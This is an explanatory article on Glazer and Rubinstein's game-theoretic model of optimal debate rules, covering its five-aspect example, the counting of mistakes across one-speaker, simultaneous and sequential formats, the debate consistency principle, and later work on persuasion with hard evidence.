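# Glazer and Rubinstein's model of optimal debate rules

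## The question and the model of 2001

Glazer and Rubinstein's model of optimal debate rules, from economic theory, describes a debate between two people who know all the relevant facts and want opposite decisions. They argue before a listener who knows none of the facts, has to make the decision, and has time for only two arguments. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein, economists at Tel Aviv University, wanted to know which rules of debate give the listener the best chance of deciding correctly. In their example, which has five facts, the best rules let one side answer the other, and the listener judges the answer partly by the argument it responds to.

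Glazer and Rubinstein (1997) first circulated the model as a working paper, and *Games and Economic Behavior* published it in 2001. In *Economics and Language*, Rubinstein (1999) attributes all his academic research to a childhood desire to understand how people argue.

### Why Manila answers Bangkok

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) begin *Debates and Decisions* with a question they put to students. Each student imagines trying to convince the audience at a public debate that the level of education has recently risen in most of the world's capitals. An opponent presents indisputable evidence that it has fallen in Bangkok. The student has equally indisputable evidence that it has risen in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels, but has time to present only one of the four. The question is which city would make the strongest reply.

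Of 38 students who read the question (in Hebrew), 50% chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. A second group of 62 read the same question with Amsterdam in place of Bangkok, and 78% chose Brussels. The most popular reply therefore changed with the argument it had to answer. On the face of it, the choice should not matter, because the claim is about most capitals and each capital counts once, whatever its distance from the city in the opposing argument.

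One could object that the students thought conditions in neighbouring cities were related, so that news from Manila would be evidence about Bangkok. Glazer and Rubinstein therefore tried a question less likely to prompt such beliefs. Two friends argue before a third party about which of two television channels is better. Both have the same five reports by a respected expert, one naming the better channel for each weekday. One friend quotes Tuesday's report, which favours channel A. The other has time to quote only one report in reply, and Wednesday's and Thursday's both favour channel B. About 69% of 58 students thought Wednesday's was the better reply. If the students had chosen at random, a majority that large for Wednesday would occur less than once in 200 tries. But the question mentioned Wednesday before Thursday, and Glazer and Rubinstein do not report checking whether the order mattered.

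Glazer and Rubinstein report a survey for a later example in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*. They asked students to imagine disagreeing with a friend about a new band. The friend praises the musician on the far left, and the students had to say whether it was better to reply that the man right next to him was terrible or that the one fourth from the left was. About 66% preferred the reply about the neighbour, whichever reply came first in the question.

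These are small classroom surveys, and Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) call for more experimental research before anyone treats their intuition as an established finding. A larger survey gave similar results. Rubinstein (2012), in *Economics, Pragmatics and Seven Traps*, reports that of about 600 students, 51% chose Manila against Bangkok, 23% chose Mexico City, and 13% each chose Cairo and Brussels, and that 71% chose Brussels against Amsterdam. He then warns readers not to trust him too quickly, because they do not know who the respondents were or whether he has left out surveys that failed, and he has an obvious interest in persuading them.

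If the pattern is real, the most likely explanation is that people infer more from a reply than its literal content. An audience that has just heard about Bangkok expects a reply about a nearby city. If the speaker offers Mexico City, the audience concludes that he had nothing good to report from Manila, and counts two cities against him and one for him. If he offers Manila, the count is one city for him and one against, and the audience has no reason to conclude anything about the other cities.

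People also make this kind of inference in ordinary conversation. When someone in London says on the telephone that it isn't raining hard, the caller understands that it is raining. Paul Grice, who founded the philosophical study of such inferences, derived them from a cooperative principle. Speaker and hearer want the same thing, so the hearer can assume that the speaker is trying to be informative and relevant. This explanation doesn't work for a debate, where the speaker may well want to mislead. Glazer and Rubinstein look for another by asking whether a listener who wants to find the truth but has little time would do well to adopt a convention of drawing such inferences.

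### Hard evidence before 2001

Put that way, the question falls under mechanism design, the part of economics that works backwards from a desired result to the rules of a game. The designer expects the players to follow their own interests, and looks for rules that will lead them to the result he wants. A familiar example is to let one child cut the cake and the other choose a piece. In much of this theory, the players can say anything they like about what they know. Kartik and Tercieux (2012) write that almost all of the literature on one central problem of the field assumes that people can manipulate their information "without restraint".

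Hard evidence restrains a speaker because he can withhold it but cannot fake it. Contracts and laboratory results roughly fit this description, but a bare assurance does not. Formally, a piece of hard evidence rules out every state of the world in which the speaker could not have produced it. A listener can also learn from what the speaker does not produce, by asking why he withheld it.

The best-known result about hard evidence takes that idea to its limit. If sellers can prove the quality of their goods, the seller with the best goods will do so. Buyers then infer that a silent seller's goods are not the best, so the seller with the second-best goods has a reason to prove their quality too. The same reasoning applies to each seller in turn, until only the seller with the worst goods has nothing to gain by speaking. Economists call this unravelling, and *False Modesty*, a later paper on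 disclosure, traces it to work from 1978.

There is little reason to hear two interested parties if one reveals everything. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, a working paper published in a journal in 1986, found that a decision maker may not need competing parties if he reasons strategically and knows enough about the relevant facts and what the parties want. If he lacks either the reasoning or the knowledge, competition will not generally make up for it, although both matter less when the parties' interests are sharply opposed.

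In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, Shin (1994) studied a case in which unravelling fails. An arbitrator must decide how much a defendant owes a plaintiff. Each side may have learned that the true sum lies above or below certain values. The arbitrator cannot verify how much either side knows, so a side may be silent because it is uninformed. In the equilibrium Shin describes, each side reports the information that favours it and withholds the rest.

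Lipman and Seppi (1995) reached a more hopeful result in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*. They showed that the listener can reach full and correct conclusions with surprisingly little proof if he knows that the speakers have conflicting preferences over his actions. Whenever he is about to draw a wrong conclusion, one of them has an incentive to correct it. Unlike the debaters in the 2001 model, their speakers can make claims as well as prove things.

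Glazer and Rubinstein consider Fishman and Hagerty's *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (1990) the paper closest in spirit to theirs. Fishman and Hagerty asked how much choice to leave a speaker who can verifiably disclose only part of what he knows. In Glazer and Rubinstein's retelling, the truth is High or Low with equal probability. A single speaker sees several signals, each of which matches the truth with the same probability, above one half. He wants the listener to believe High, and he may show one signal.

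The best rule puts the signals in an order, though all are equally reliable. If the speaker shows the third signal, the listener infers that the first and second both came out Low.

An example with three signals, each right two times in three, shows how ordering the signals helps. If the listener treats every High signal alike, he learns from one only that at least one of the three came out High. That is usually true, so his belief in High rises from 50% to just 58%. With an order in place, a High on the first signal raises his belief to 67%. A High on the second leaves it at 50%, because he infers that the first was Low, and a High on the third lowers it to 33%. The speaker therefore shows the earliest High signal he has, as the rule presumes. On average, the probability that the listener gives to the false answer falls from about 0.44 to about 0.42. This modest gain comes entirely from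 treating equally accurate signals differently. Fishman and Hagerty conclude more generally that limiting a speaker's discretion can make disclosure more informative.

The Manila inference works in much the same way, except that the order depends on which city the opponent has just named.

### The model

The 2001 model reduces a debate to five facts, called aspects and numbered 1 to 5. Each aspect is equally likely to favour debater 1 or debater 2, independently of the others. A state lists which debater each aspect favours, so there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely states. In the state (1,1,2,2,1), for example, aspects 1, 2 and 5 favour debater 1, and aspects 3 and 4 favour debater 2.

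The listener must choose between two outcomes, one for each debater, and the correct outcome is the one that a majority of the aspects support. He does not know the state, but both debaters know it completely, and each wants his own outcome whatever the state is.

A debater can only present arguments. An argument is a truthful, proven statement that a given aspect favours him. He cannot lie, make unproven claims, raise an aspect that favours his opponent or, as Glazer and Rubinstein add, shout or curse. If he has no argument to present on his turn, he loses. A counterargument is an argument made in reply to the other debater's argument.

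Under these restrictions, the debaters' preferences stay the same from state to state, but their available moves vary because the facts determine what each debater can prove. This reverses the usual set-up of mechanism design, in which preferences vary and moves are fixed. In *Sequential versus simultaneous debates*, a set of reading-group slides on the model, Blanchenay (2010) wonders whether letting debaters lie, but with an infinite penalty, would restore the usual set-up.

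Glazer and Rubinstein limit the debate to two arguments in total and consider three formats. In a one-speaker debate, one debater presents two arguments and the other stays silent. In a simultaneous debate, each debater presents one argument without knowing the other's choice. In a sequential debate, one debater presents an argument and the other responds with a counterargument. Each format also needs a persuasion rule, which assigns a winner to every set of arguments the debaters might present. The debaters know the rule before they begin, and the listener follows it.

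The state (1,1,2,2,1) gives the debaters these options if debater 1 is the single speaker or opens the sequential debate:

| Format | Debater 1 can present | Debater 2 can present | Possible debates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One speaker | 1 and 2, 1 and 5, or 2 and 5 | nothing | 3 |
| Simultaneous | 1, 2 or 5 | 3 or 4 | 6 |
| Sequential | 1, 2 or 5 | 3 or 4, after hearing debater 1 | 6 |

The persuasion rule determines which of these debates takes place. In their expository note, Glazer and Rubinstein illustrate the sequential format with a simple rule that is not the best available. Debater 2 wins if he answers an argument about one aspect with an argument about the next aspect in the list, so that 2 answers 1, 3 answers 2, and so on. He also wins if debater 1 opens with aspect 5 or has nothing to say. Otherwise debater 1 wins.

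In the state (1,1,2,2,1), debater 1 would lose if he opened with aspect 2, because debater 2 could answer with aspect 3, and he would lose at once if he opened with aspect 5. The only good answer to aspect 1 is aspect 2, which does not support debater 2. Debater 1 looks ahead, so he opens with aspect 1 and wins. This is the right outcome, because three of the five aspects support him.

The same rule produces mistakes in other states, where a mistake is a state in which optimal play by both debaters leads to the wrong outcome. Debater 1 wins whenever two neighbouring aspects in the list favour him, even if no others do, so he wins wrongly in four states, such as (1,1,2,2,2). In (1,2,1,2,1) he has a majority but no two neighbours, so debater 2 can answer any argument he makes, and he wrongly loses. The rule therefore produces five mistakes, and since the 32 states are equally likely, the listener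 errs with probability 5/32. Ignoring the debate and always picking the same debater would produce sixteen mistakes.

In a simultaneous debate, a state can count as half a mistake. Suppose the aspects sit in a circle, so that 5 is next to 1, and debater 2 wins if he names a neighbour of the aspect that debater 1 names. In the state (1,1,2,2,2), debater 1 can name aspect 1 or 2. Aspect 5 beats aspect 1 and aspect 3 beats aspect 2, but debater 2 has no aspect that beats both, and he must choose without knowing which one debater 1 will name. Both debaters do best to randomise, and each wins half the time, so this state counts as half a mistake. An optimal design minimises the total number of mistakes over all 32 states.

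The total gives every mistake the same weight. Ruling against debater 1 when all five aspects favour him counts no more than ruling against him when three do, although Glazer and Rubinstein grant that the first feels like the bigger error. The listener is not a player in their game, and a fictitious designer chooses the persuasion rule for him. Rubinstein suggests that this designer could be evolutionary forces, or in some settings the listener himself when he is the boss, but concedes that "we are not really sure what we are doing".

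### Why only two arguments

The model's problem is interesting because the listener can hear only two arguments. If he had time for three, he could ask debater 1 to prove that three aspects favor him, and rule for debater 1 only if he succeeded. Three out of five is a majority, so the listener would never make a mistake and would not need to hear debater 2. With only three aspects, two arguments would be enough to do the same, which is why Glazer and Rubinstein use five.

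Glazer and Rubinstein defend the limit on arguments as realistic. An argument in court may require a witness, one in science may require an explanation of why a finding supports a hypothesis, and the listener has limited time and attention. Two is the smallest number of arguments that allows a reply. They wanted to show a piece of logic in the simplest possible example, and they say explicitly that they offer no general theory of debates.

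Under this limit, the listener learns almost nothing by counting arguments. A single speaker who proves two aspects may have a majority or only those two. Counting is even less useful when each side makes one argument, because in 30 of the 32 states both debaters have at least one aspect in their favour, and the score is one all whoever deserves to win. A sequential debate can therefore help the listener only through which argument the first debater chose and which one the second found to set against it.

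## What the 2001 paper proved

The paper's main claim is that, of the three formats, only a sequential debate can be optimal, and that every optimal rule for a sequential debate treats some pairs of arguments in a way that looks inconsistent. Glazer and Rubinstein prove this by counting alone, finding the smallest possible number of mistakes in each format. Two of the printed counts contain slips, but neither overturns the result.

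The counting is easiest if each state is described by the aspects that favour debater 1, which he is said to hold. For example, he holds {1,2} in (1,1,2,2,2) and should lose, while in (1,2,1,2,1) he holds {1,3,5} and should win. He holds exactly two aspects in ten of the 32 states and exactly three in another ten, and almost all the difficulty is in telling these two groups apart.

### One speaker

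Suppose only debater 1 speaks. The simplest rule lets him win with any two arguments. He then wins whenever he should, but he also wrongly wins in all ten states where he holds exactly two aspects. If the two aspects must be neighbours in the list, the number of mistakes falls to five, in the same states as under the simple sequential rule described earlier.

The best rule divides the aspects into two groups, {1,2,3} and {4,5}, and requires debater 1 to give two arguments from the same group. Anyone who holds three aspects must have two in one group, so debater 1 never loses wrongly. He wins wrongly only when he holds exactly {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} or {4,5}. These four mistakes give an error probability of 1/8.

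No one-speaker rule produces fewer than four mistakes. Each pair the listener accepts produces one wrong win, in the state where debater 1 holds only that pair. It also lets him win in three of the ten states where he holds exactly three aspects. If the listener accepts three pairs, debater 1 can therefore win in at most nine of those ten states, so the three wrong wins and at least one wrong loss make at least four mistakes. Accepting two pairs leads to at least six mistakes, and accepting fewer leads to more. Accepting four or more pairs leads to at least four wrong wins. Glazer and Rubinstein also show that the two-group rule is the only one that achieves four mistakes, apart from relabelling the aspects or changing the speaker.

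There is little sign that people already reason this way. In *Economics, Pragmatics and Seven Traps*, Rubinstein describes an exam with three questions on one page and two on another, where the candidate has time to answer only two. He asked 1,300 people whether two correct answers from the three-question page or one from each page would better convince them that the candidate was above average. Of these, 28% chose two from the three-question page, 19% chose one from each page, and over half saw no difference.

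Grouping can also help when there are more aspects, if the groups are small. In *Natural Rules for Optimal Debates*, Chevaleyre and Maudet ran computer experiments with 21 aspects and a single speaker who had to present three arguments from the same group. With three groups, the best division they found gave the wrong result in 47% of states, hardly better than tossing a coin. With seven groups of three, the error rate fell to 21%.

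### Sequential debates

A single speaker with two arguments can prove only two aspects. In a sequential debate the listener can sometimes verify three, because he also learns from debater 2's failure to give a valid answer. Suppose that only aspect 3 or aspect 5 counts as an answer to aspect 2. If debater 1 opens with 2 and debater 2 can produce neither answer, then 2, 3 and 5 must all favour debater 1, which gives him a majority.

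Glazer and Rubinstein's optimal rule works like this for three of the five openings:

| Debater 1 opens with | Debater 2 wins only if he replies with | The opening succeeds if debater 1 holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 2, 4 and 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 1, 4 and 5 |

Each entry in the last column is a winning set, which consists of an opening and all the replies that would defeat it. Debater 1 wins in a state if he holds all the aspects in at least one winning set.

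The rule makes three mistakes. In (1,1,2,2,2), debater 1 opens with aspect 1 and wins when he should lose, because debater 2 does not have aspect 2. In (2,2,1,1,2), he again wins when he should lose, this time by opening with aspect 3. In (1,2,1,2,1), he should win but cannot, since debater 2 can answer aspect 1 with aspect 2, and either aspect 3 or aspect 5 with aspect 4. The error probability is 3/32, or about 9%.

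To show that no sequential rule does better, Glazer and Rubinstein describe a rule entirely by its winning sets. A rule has at most five of these sets, one for each opening. If debater 2 has no winning reply to some opening, the winning set for that opening is a single aspect, and debater 1 wins wrongly when he holds that aspect alone or with one of the other four. The rule then makes at least five mistakes, so a good rule has no such opening.

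A winning set of two aspects costs one mistake and lets debater 1 win in three of the ten states where he holds exactly three. A winning set of three costs nothing, but it covers only one of those ten states. A larger set covers none of them. The best totals are therefore:

| Winning sets of two aspects | Three-aspect states covered, at most | Wrong wins | Wrong losses, at least | Mistakes, at least |
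| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

With four or five sets of two, the wrong wins alone exceed three. The minimum is therefore three.

More than one rule achieves the minimum of three mistakes. Under one such rule, the only successful counterarguments are 2 against 1, 3 or 5 against 2, 1 or 5 against 3, 3 against 4, and 4 against 5. Debater 1 then always wins when he should, and he wins wrongly only when the aspects supporting him are exactly {1,2}, {3,4} or {4,5}.

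Glazer and Rubinstein also consider a hybrid format, in which the opening argument determines whether debater 1 speaks again or debater 2 replies. In an appendix to their December 2000 version, they prove that this format's minimum number of mistakes is also three, so the extra flexibility does not reduce it.

### Simultaneous debates

If the debaters speak at the same time, debater 2 cannot fit his argument to debater 1's, so the listener learns much less from his choice. The circle rule, under which debater 2 wins by naming a neighbour, never gives a wrong verdict with certainty. But it decides ten states by an even lottery, and each counts as half a mistake, for a total of five. Glazer and Rubinstein state that five is the minimum for this format.

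By this reference's own calculation, the minimum is 4.5. The following rule achieves it:

| Debater 1's argument | Beats debater 2's | Loses to debater 2's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2, 4, 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 5 |
| 4 | 2, 3 | 1, 5 |
| 5 | nothing | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Across all 32 states, there are two full mistakes and five even lotteries, each counted as half a mistake, for a total of 4.5. Debater 1 rightly loses whenever he holds no aspect or one, and rightly wins whenever he holds four or five. Among the ten states where he holds two, he wrongly wins with {1,3}, because argument 1 beats every argument debater 2 has, and with {2,4}, because argument 2 does the same. The result is an even lottery with {1,2}, {1,4} or {2,3}. At {1,2}, for instance, debater 2 can beat argument 1 with 3 and argument 2 with 4, but he has nothing that beats both. Debater 1 rightly loses in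 the other five. Among the ten states where he holds three, {1,2,5} and {3,4,5} end in an even lottery, and he rightly wins the other eight.

Glazer and Rubinstein miss this rule in the printed proof because they overcount some mistakes. They first count half a mistake for each of the twenty states in which debater 1 holds two or three aspects. They then subtract the half where the right debater has an argument that is certain to win, and add a whole mistake where the wrong debater has one. But they never subtract the half already counted for those wrong verdicts, so each counts as one and a half mistakes. Their May 2000 draft and the December version contain the same count.

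With the count corrected, the lower bound is five mistakes, less half a mistake for each argument that never wins. The rule above has one such argument, debater 1's argument 5, so its bound is 4.5. A second such argument does not lower the bound further. If arguing a particular aspect never wins for either debater, the verdict depends only on the other four aspects. Each of the six even splits of those four produces one mistake, because the listener gives the same verdict whichever debater the fifth aspect favours. If one debater has two or more arguments that never win, a check of the possible cases again gives at least 4.5 mistakes.

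The main claim still holds, since 4.5 mistakes is more than the four under the best one-speaker rule and the three under the best sequential rule. In this model, the listener does better with one debater than with two who speak at once, and he gains from a second debater only if that debater can reply.

### The debate consistency principle

Glazer and Rubinstein define a debate consistency principle, which one might expect a good listener to follow. If argument x wins when the other side replies with y, then y should not win when the other side replies with x. A listener who ranked the five arguments by strength and always let the stronger one win would satisfy this principle.

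Glazer and Rubinstein's optimal rule violates this principle. If debater 1 opens with aspect 1 and debater 2 replies with aspect 3, debater 1 wins, because only aspect 2 counters aspect 1. If debater 1 opens with aspect 3 and debater 2 replies with aspect 1, debater 1 also wins, because only aspect 4 counters aspect 3. The rule violates the principle in the same way for aspects 1 and 4, and for aspects 3 and 5.

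Every optimal rule violates the principle. This is a stronger result than showing that some rule violates it, since a listener who always ruled for the first speaker would do so with every pair. The proof relies on counting the winning sets. To make only three mistakes, a rule must have either two winning sets of two aspects and three of three, or three of two and two of three. Any larger or repeated set would leave too many three-aspect states uncovered. (With three sets of two, at least two of them share an aspect and so cover a common state, so the three sets together cover at most eight states.) A set of two contains one winning reply and a set of three contains two, so an optimal rule has seven or eight winning replies in all.

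Five aspects form ten pairs. The principle requires at least one aspect in each pair to be a winning reply to the other. Eight winning replies can cover at most eight pairs, so at least two pairs violate the principle.

The printed proof also gets eight, but it counts the pairs that lie inside a winning set instead of the winning replies. That count can exceed eight, since the winning sets of the optimal table contain nine of the ten pairs. The pair {3,5}, for example, lies inside {2,3,5} because 3 and 5 both answer 2, although neither answers the other. Glazer and Rubinstein repeat the slip in a later expository note, where they also state the principle more strictly, requiring that exactly one aspect in each pair answer the other. Under that version, 4 and 5 also violate the principle because each answers the other.

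Requiring a sequential rule to satisfy the principle would increase its mistakes to at least five. This happens, for example, if the aspects are arranged in a circle and each opening argument loses to either of the next two.

### What a distant reply admits

The violations make sense once the listener considers why debater 2 chose his reply. Suppose debater 1 opens with aspect 1 and debater 2 replies with aspect 3. Taken literally, the arguments show one aspect in favour of each debater. But debater 2 would have won by replying with aspect 2, so by choosing aspect 3 he in effect admits that aspect 2 favours debater 1. The listener can therefore count two aspects for debater 1 and one for debater 2, with aspects 4 and 5 still unknown. If debater 1 had opened with aspect 2 instead, the same reply about aspect 3 would have won.

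Glazer and Rubinstein explain the preference for Manila in the same way. Manila was not an especially strong argument on its own. In *Economics and Language*, Rubinstein reports that when 24 students chose an opening argument, without having to answer Bangkok, 21% chose Manila, the same share as chose Mexico City and slightly less than chose Cairo or Brussels.

Grice called this kind of meaning conversational implicature. Rubinstein points out that working out an implicature is already strategic reasoning, because the hearer has to think about what the speaker expects him to infer. In the model, this reasoning is useful even though the debaters are not cooperating with the listener. He can make fewer mistakes by reading admissions into their replies, provided that the debaters know this convention and he keeps to it.

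This shows that such a convention can be reasonable, but not that the convention people actually use is the best one, as Glazer and Rubinstein acknowledge. Nobody argues by the optimal table, which has no natural description. Glazer and Rubinstein expect real rules to be ones that people can state in ordinary language, using a relation that already comes to mind.

For the five cities, the obvious relation is a division into "Far East" (Bangkok and Manila) and "not Far East" (Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels). The best sequential rule in those terms requires debater 2 to answer a city with another from the same group. Debater 1 then wins only if he holds a whole group. He wins wrongly when he holds just the two Far Eastern cities and loses wrongly in the six states where he holds one of them and two of the others, for a total of seven mistakes. The optimal one-speaker rule described earlier,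 which requires the speaker to present two cities from the same group, produces only four.

So with this vocabulary the ranking of the formats reverses, and the listener would do better without a reply. The expository note also covers other vocabularies for sequential debates. If the aspects lie on a line and the debaters can say only whether a reply concerns a neighbour of the first aspect, the best rule requires a neighbour and makes five mistakes, which is no better than asking a single speaker for two neighbours. If the aspects are two married couples and a single person, and a reply can refer to someone's spouse, the minimum is six mistakes. If the aspects have only an order of rank, the minimum is ten, and the listener would do just as well to decide by the top-ranked aspect alone.

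The rule about neighbours comes closest to what the students seemed to have in mind, but under it the listener has no reason to prefer a reply over a second argument from the same speaker. The model can therefore explain why a nearby reply might count for more once a debate includes a reply, but it is less successful at explaining why people limited to such simple terms would want the reply. Glazer and Rubinstein say they did not study how the limits of natural language affect the optimal design.

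## Persuasion and evidence games after 2001

In the debates described so far, the listener always follows his rule. After hearing both debaters, though, he may prefer a different verdict from the rule's. If the debaters foresee this, they will argue differently, and the rule may lead to more errors. The listener can prevent this by committing to the rule before the debate starts. Commitment is unnecessary if the rule is credible, meaning that he would still want to follow it after hearing the arguments and working out why the debaters chose them.

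Glazer and Rubinstein found that their optimal rule for sequential debates is credible. They showed this by making the listener a third player, who gives whichever verdict he thinks is more likely to be right. Debater 1 opens with the first argument that debater 2 cannot successfully answer, or with his first available argument if there is none. Debater 2 gives his first successful answer if he has one, and otherwise his first available argument.

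Suppose that debater 1 opens with aspect 1 and debater 2 replies with aspect 3. As before, this reply admits that aspect 2 favours debater 1. Debater 1 then has a majority unless aspects 4 and 5 both favour debater 2, so he deserves to win with probability 0.75, and the listener is willing to let him win, as the rule requires. If debater 2 instead replies with aspect 2, five states are consistent with what the listener has heard, and debater 1 deserves to win in only one of them, so the listener is again willing to follow the rule, which now makes debater 2 the winner.

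Even if a rule is credible, people may end up using another, because the same game has other equilibria (sets of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only his own). In one equilibrium that Glazer and Rubinstein consider particularly natural, debater 1 names the first aspect in his favour, and debater 2 replies with the next aspect in the list that favours him. The listener assumes that any aspects before debater 1's argument favour debater 2, and that any between the two arguments favour debater 1. He then counts the aspects on each side and chooses the debater with more, or debater 1 if they tie.

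This equilibrium produces seven mistakes. Five arise because debater 1 can never lose the count if he opens with aspect 1, so he wins even when he holds only that aspect or that aspect and one other. In Glazer and Rubinstein's example, (1,1,2,2,2), debater 2 replies to aspect 1 with aspect 3. The listener correctly infers that aspect 2 favours debater 1, counts two aspects to one, and wrongly decides for him. In the other two mistakes, debater 1 wins when he holds {2,3} and loses when he holds {2,4,5}.

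The listener's convention here resembles the one the students seemed to apply to Bangkok and Manila. Such a convention can hold in equilibrium and still lead the listener to make more mistakes than the best one-speaker rule, which makes four. Committing to the optimal rule could therefore help him, even though the rule is already credible, because it would settle which equilibrium the debaters expect.

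### One speaker and one check

In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), Glazer and Rubinstein studied a simpler situation in which they could answer the question more generally. A job applicant describes his performance in two previous jobs, and the prospective employer has time to interview only one of the two previous employers. The applicant wants the job whatever his record, but the prospective employer wants to hire him only if his record is good enough.

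Unlike the 2001 debate, this model has no opponent, and the speaker can claim anything, true or false. The listener chooses which aspect to check, possibly at random. A persuasion rule now specifies how he responds to each claim and to what he finds.

The main tool is an inequality about three applicants. One did well in both jobs and deserves to be hired. The other two each did well in only one job, one in the first and the other in the second, and neither deserves to be hired. Under any rule, the probabilities of a wrong decision about these three applicants add up to at least one.

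To see why, suppose that the deserving applicant makes whichever claim gives him the best chance. Rejecting him is a mistake. If the employer accepts him after checking one job, the employer would also have accepted an applicant who did well only in that job and made the same claim. If the employer accepts him without checking, any of the three applicants would have been accepted with that claim. Each possible outcome therefore adds a mistake about at least one applicant, however the employer randomises.

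The same argument works whenever a speaker with aspects (i, j) deserves acceptance, while speakers with (i, s) and (t, j) do not. If μ is the probability of a wrong decision in each state, then

μ(i, j) + μ(i, s) + μ(t, j) ≥ 1.

Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle, because the three states form an L on a grid. It turns the search for the best rule into a linear programme. The aim is to minimise the overall probability of a mistake, which is a weighted sum of the error probabilities, while keeping those probabilities non-negative and satisfying every such linear inequality.

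A rule must also satisfy other constraints, because speakers can imitate one another. Glazer and Rubinstein construct a rule that achieves the programme's solution, which shows that these constraints can be ignored. The listener rejects anyone who admits that his request is unjustified. If the speaker claims a state that deserves acceptance, the listener rejects him outright with the error probability that the solution gives for that state, and otherwise checks one aspect and accepts if that part of the claim is true. He checks each aspect rarely enough that no undeserving speaker can succeed more often than the solution allows.

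The mathematician Noga Alon proved that, with two aspects, the programme has a solution in which every error probability is 0, 1/2 or 1. The listener therefore never needs a lottery more complex than a fair coin toss. For each claim, the listener can assign "reject", "check aspect 1" or "check aspect 2" to each side of the coin and take the action that comes up.

In one example, the aspects are two independent numbers drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and the listener wants to accept if they add up to at least 1. If he ignores the speaker, he can do no better than check one number and accept if it is at least 1/2, which gives an error probability of 1/4. He can reduce this to 1/6 by checking a number that the speaker says is at least 2/3 and accepting if it is. He then wrongly rejects speakers whose numbers are both below 2/3 but add up to at least 1, and wrongly accepts those who have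 a number above 2/3 but whose numbers add up to less than 1. On a unit square, these mistakes form three triangles with an area of 1/18 each. The L-principle shows that no rule, even a randomized one, has a lower error probability.

In another example, randomisation does help the listener. There are three aspects, each equally likely to favour the speaker or not, and he deserves acceptance if at least two favour him. He names two, and the listener tosses a coin to decide which of them to check. A speaker with a majority always passes, but one with a single favourable aspect passes half the time. Three of the eight states have exactly one favourable aspect, so the rule makes 1.5 mistakes, and the L-principle again shows that this is the minimum. A rule without randomisation makes a whole number of mistakes, so it must make at least two, which the listener can achieve by accepting anyone who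 shows that aspect 1 or aspect 2 favours him.

Randomisation helps because the speaker has to make both claims before he knows which one the listener will check. The benefit is larger when one aspect is uninformative on its own. Suppose a lawyer argues that two testimonies contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one. If each testimony can take ten equally likely values, the judge makes 5 mistakes in 100 states by checking one at random, compared with 9 under the best rule without randomisation.

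The optimal rules that Glazer and Rubinstein construct for two aspects are also credible. Their proof uses the dual of the linear programme, a companion problem with the same optimal value. The dual gives each L a weight, which they use to set how often each undeserving speaker impersonates a deserving one. Deserving speakers tell the truth. When the listener hears a claim, the speaker is then as likely to be lying about the first aspect as about the second, and neither lie is more likely than an honest claim. The listener therefore gains nothing by checking a different aspect or ignoring what he finds.

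Glazer and Rubinstein think a rule can be plausible without being credible, because a listener might stick to it for other reasons, such as his reputation. They also note that credibility is a fairly weak test, since it allows the listener to believe anything after an unexpected claim.

### When the speaker chooses the evidence

Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, returned to speakers who choose their own evidence. In each state the speaker can prove certain statements, each of which may combine several facts, and he presents one of them. The listener then accepts or rejects his request. If there are finitely many states, the listener gains nothing by randomising, and every optimal rule is credible.

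A short proof shows that the listener does not need to randomise. Suppose an optimal rule accepts some statements with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Take the lowest such probability and consider the speakers who can get no higher one. If at least half of them, weighted by how likely each state is, deserve acceptance, the listener can raise the probability to the next level in the rule without increasing his errors. If not, he can lower it to zero. Repeating this step produces an optimal rule without randomisation.

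This result is for the one-speaker debate with five aspects. Four mistakes remain the minimum even if the listener may use lotteries, and the listener can achieve this minimum without commitment. Under the two-group rule, a speaker who shows aspects 1 and 4 evidently has no pair from {1,2,3} or {4,5}, so he holds only those two and the listener is right to reject him. A speaker who shows 1 and 2 has a majority with probability at least 2/3.

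The cutoff of 2/3 in the numerical example is credible for a similar reason. If the speaker shows his higher number, t, the other is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and t. The probability that the two add up to at least 1 is then 2 − 1/t for t above 1/2. This probability exceeds one half when t is above 2/3, so a listener who had made no commitment would choose the same cutoff.

Whether a listener's best rule is credible can depend on what speakers do when they are indifferent between messages. Glazer and Rubinstein imagine a television producer looking for a guest with strong views. A candidate is a hawk (probability 0.2), a dove (0.2), a pretender who can pose as either (0.3), or an ignorant person who can only stay silent (0.3). The producer's best rule is to invite anyone who expresses a view, so that he errs only with pretenders. If pretenders pose as hawks and doves equally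 often, a candidate who sounds like a dove is a real one with probability 4/7, and the producer is willing to invite him. But if all pretenders pose as doves, most apparent doves are pretenders, and the producer would rather turn them away.

Pretenders have no reason to prefer either pose while the producer follows his rule. Glazer and Rubinstein say that credibility depends on an exactly even split, but any split between one-third and two-thirds would work. Their general proof shows that some suitable behaviour always exists. If undeserving speakers outnumbered deserving ones on an accepted statement, and none of them could switch to a statement where deserving speakers were in the majority, the listener could reduce his errors by rejecting the first statement, so the rule would not have been optimal.

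### More decisions and more parties

Glazer and Rubinstein's result can fail if the listener has three actions. In their counterexample, the speaker always prefers action 1 to action 2, and action 2 to action 3. The speaker can show only signal 1 in state 1, which has probability 0.4, but can show either signal 1 or signal 2 in state 2. The listener gains 1 if his action matches the state, loses 1 if it matches the other state, and gets 0 from action 3.

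The listener's best policy is to answer signal 2 with action 2 and signal 1 with action 3. The speaker then shows signal 2 whenever he can, and the listener earns 0.6 on average. But once the listener sees signal 1, he knows that the state is 1 and would rather take action 1. If the speaker expects that, he will show signal 1 in both states. Without commitment, the listener earns only 0.2 on average in equilibrium.

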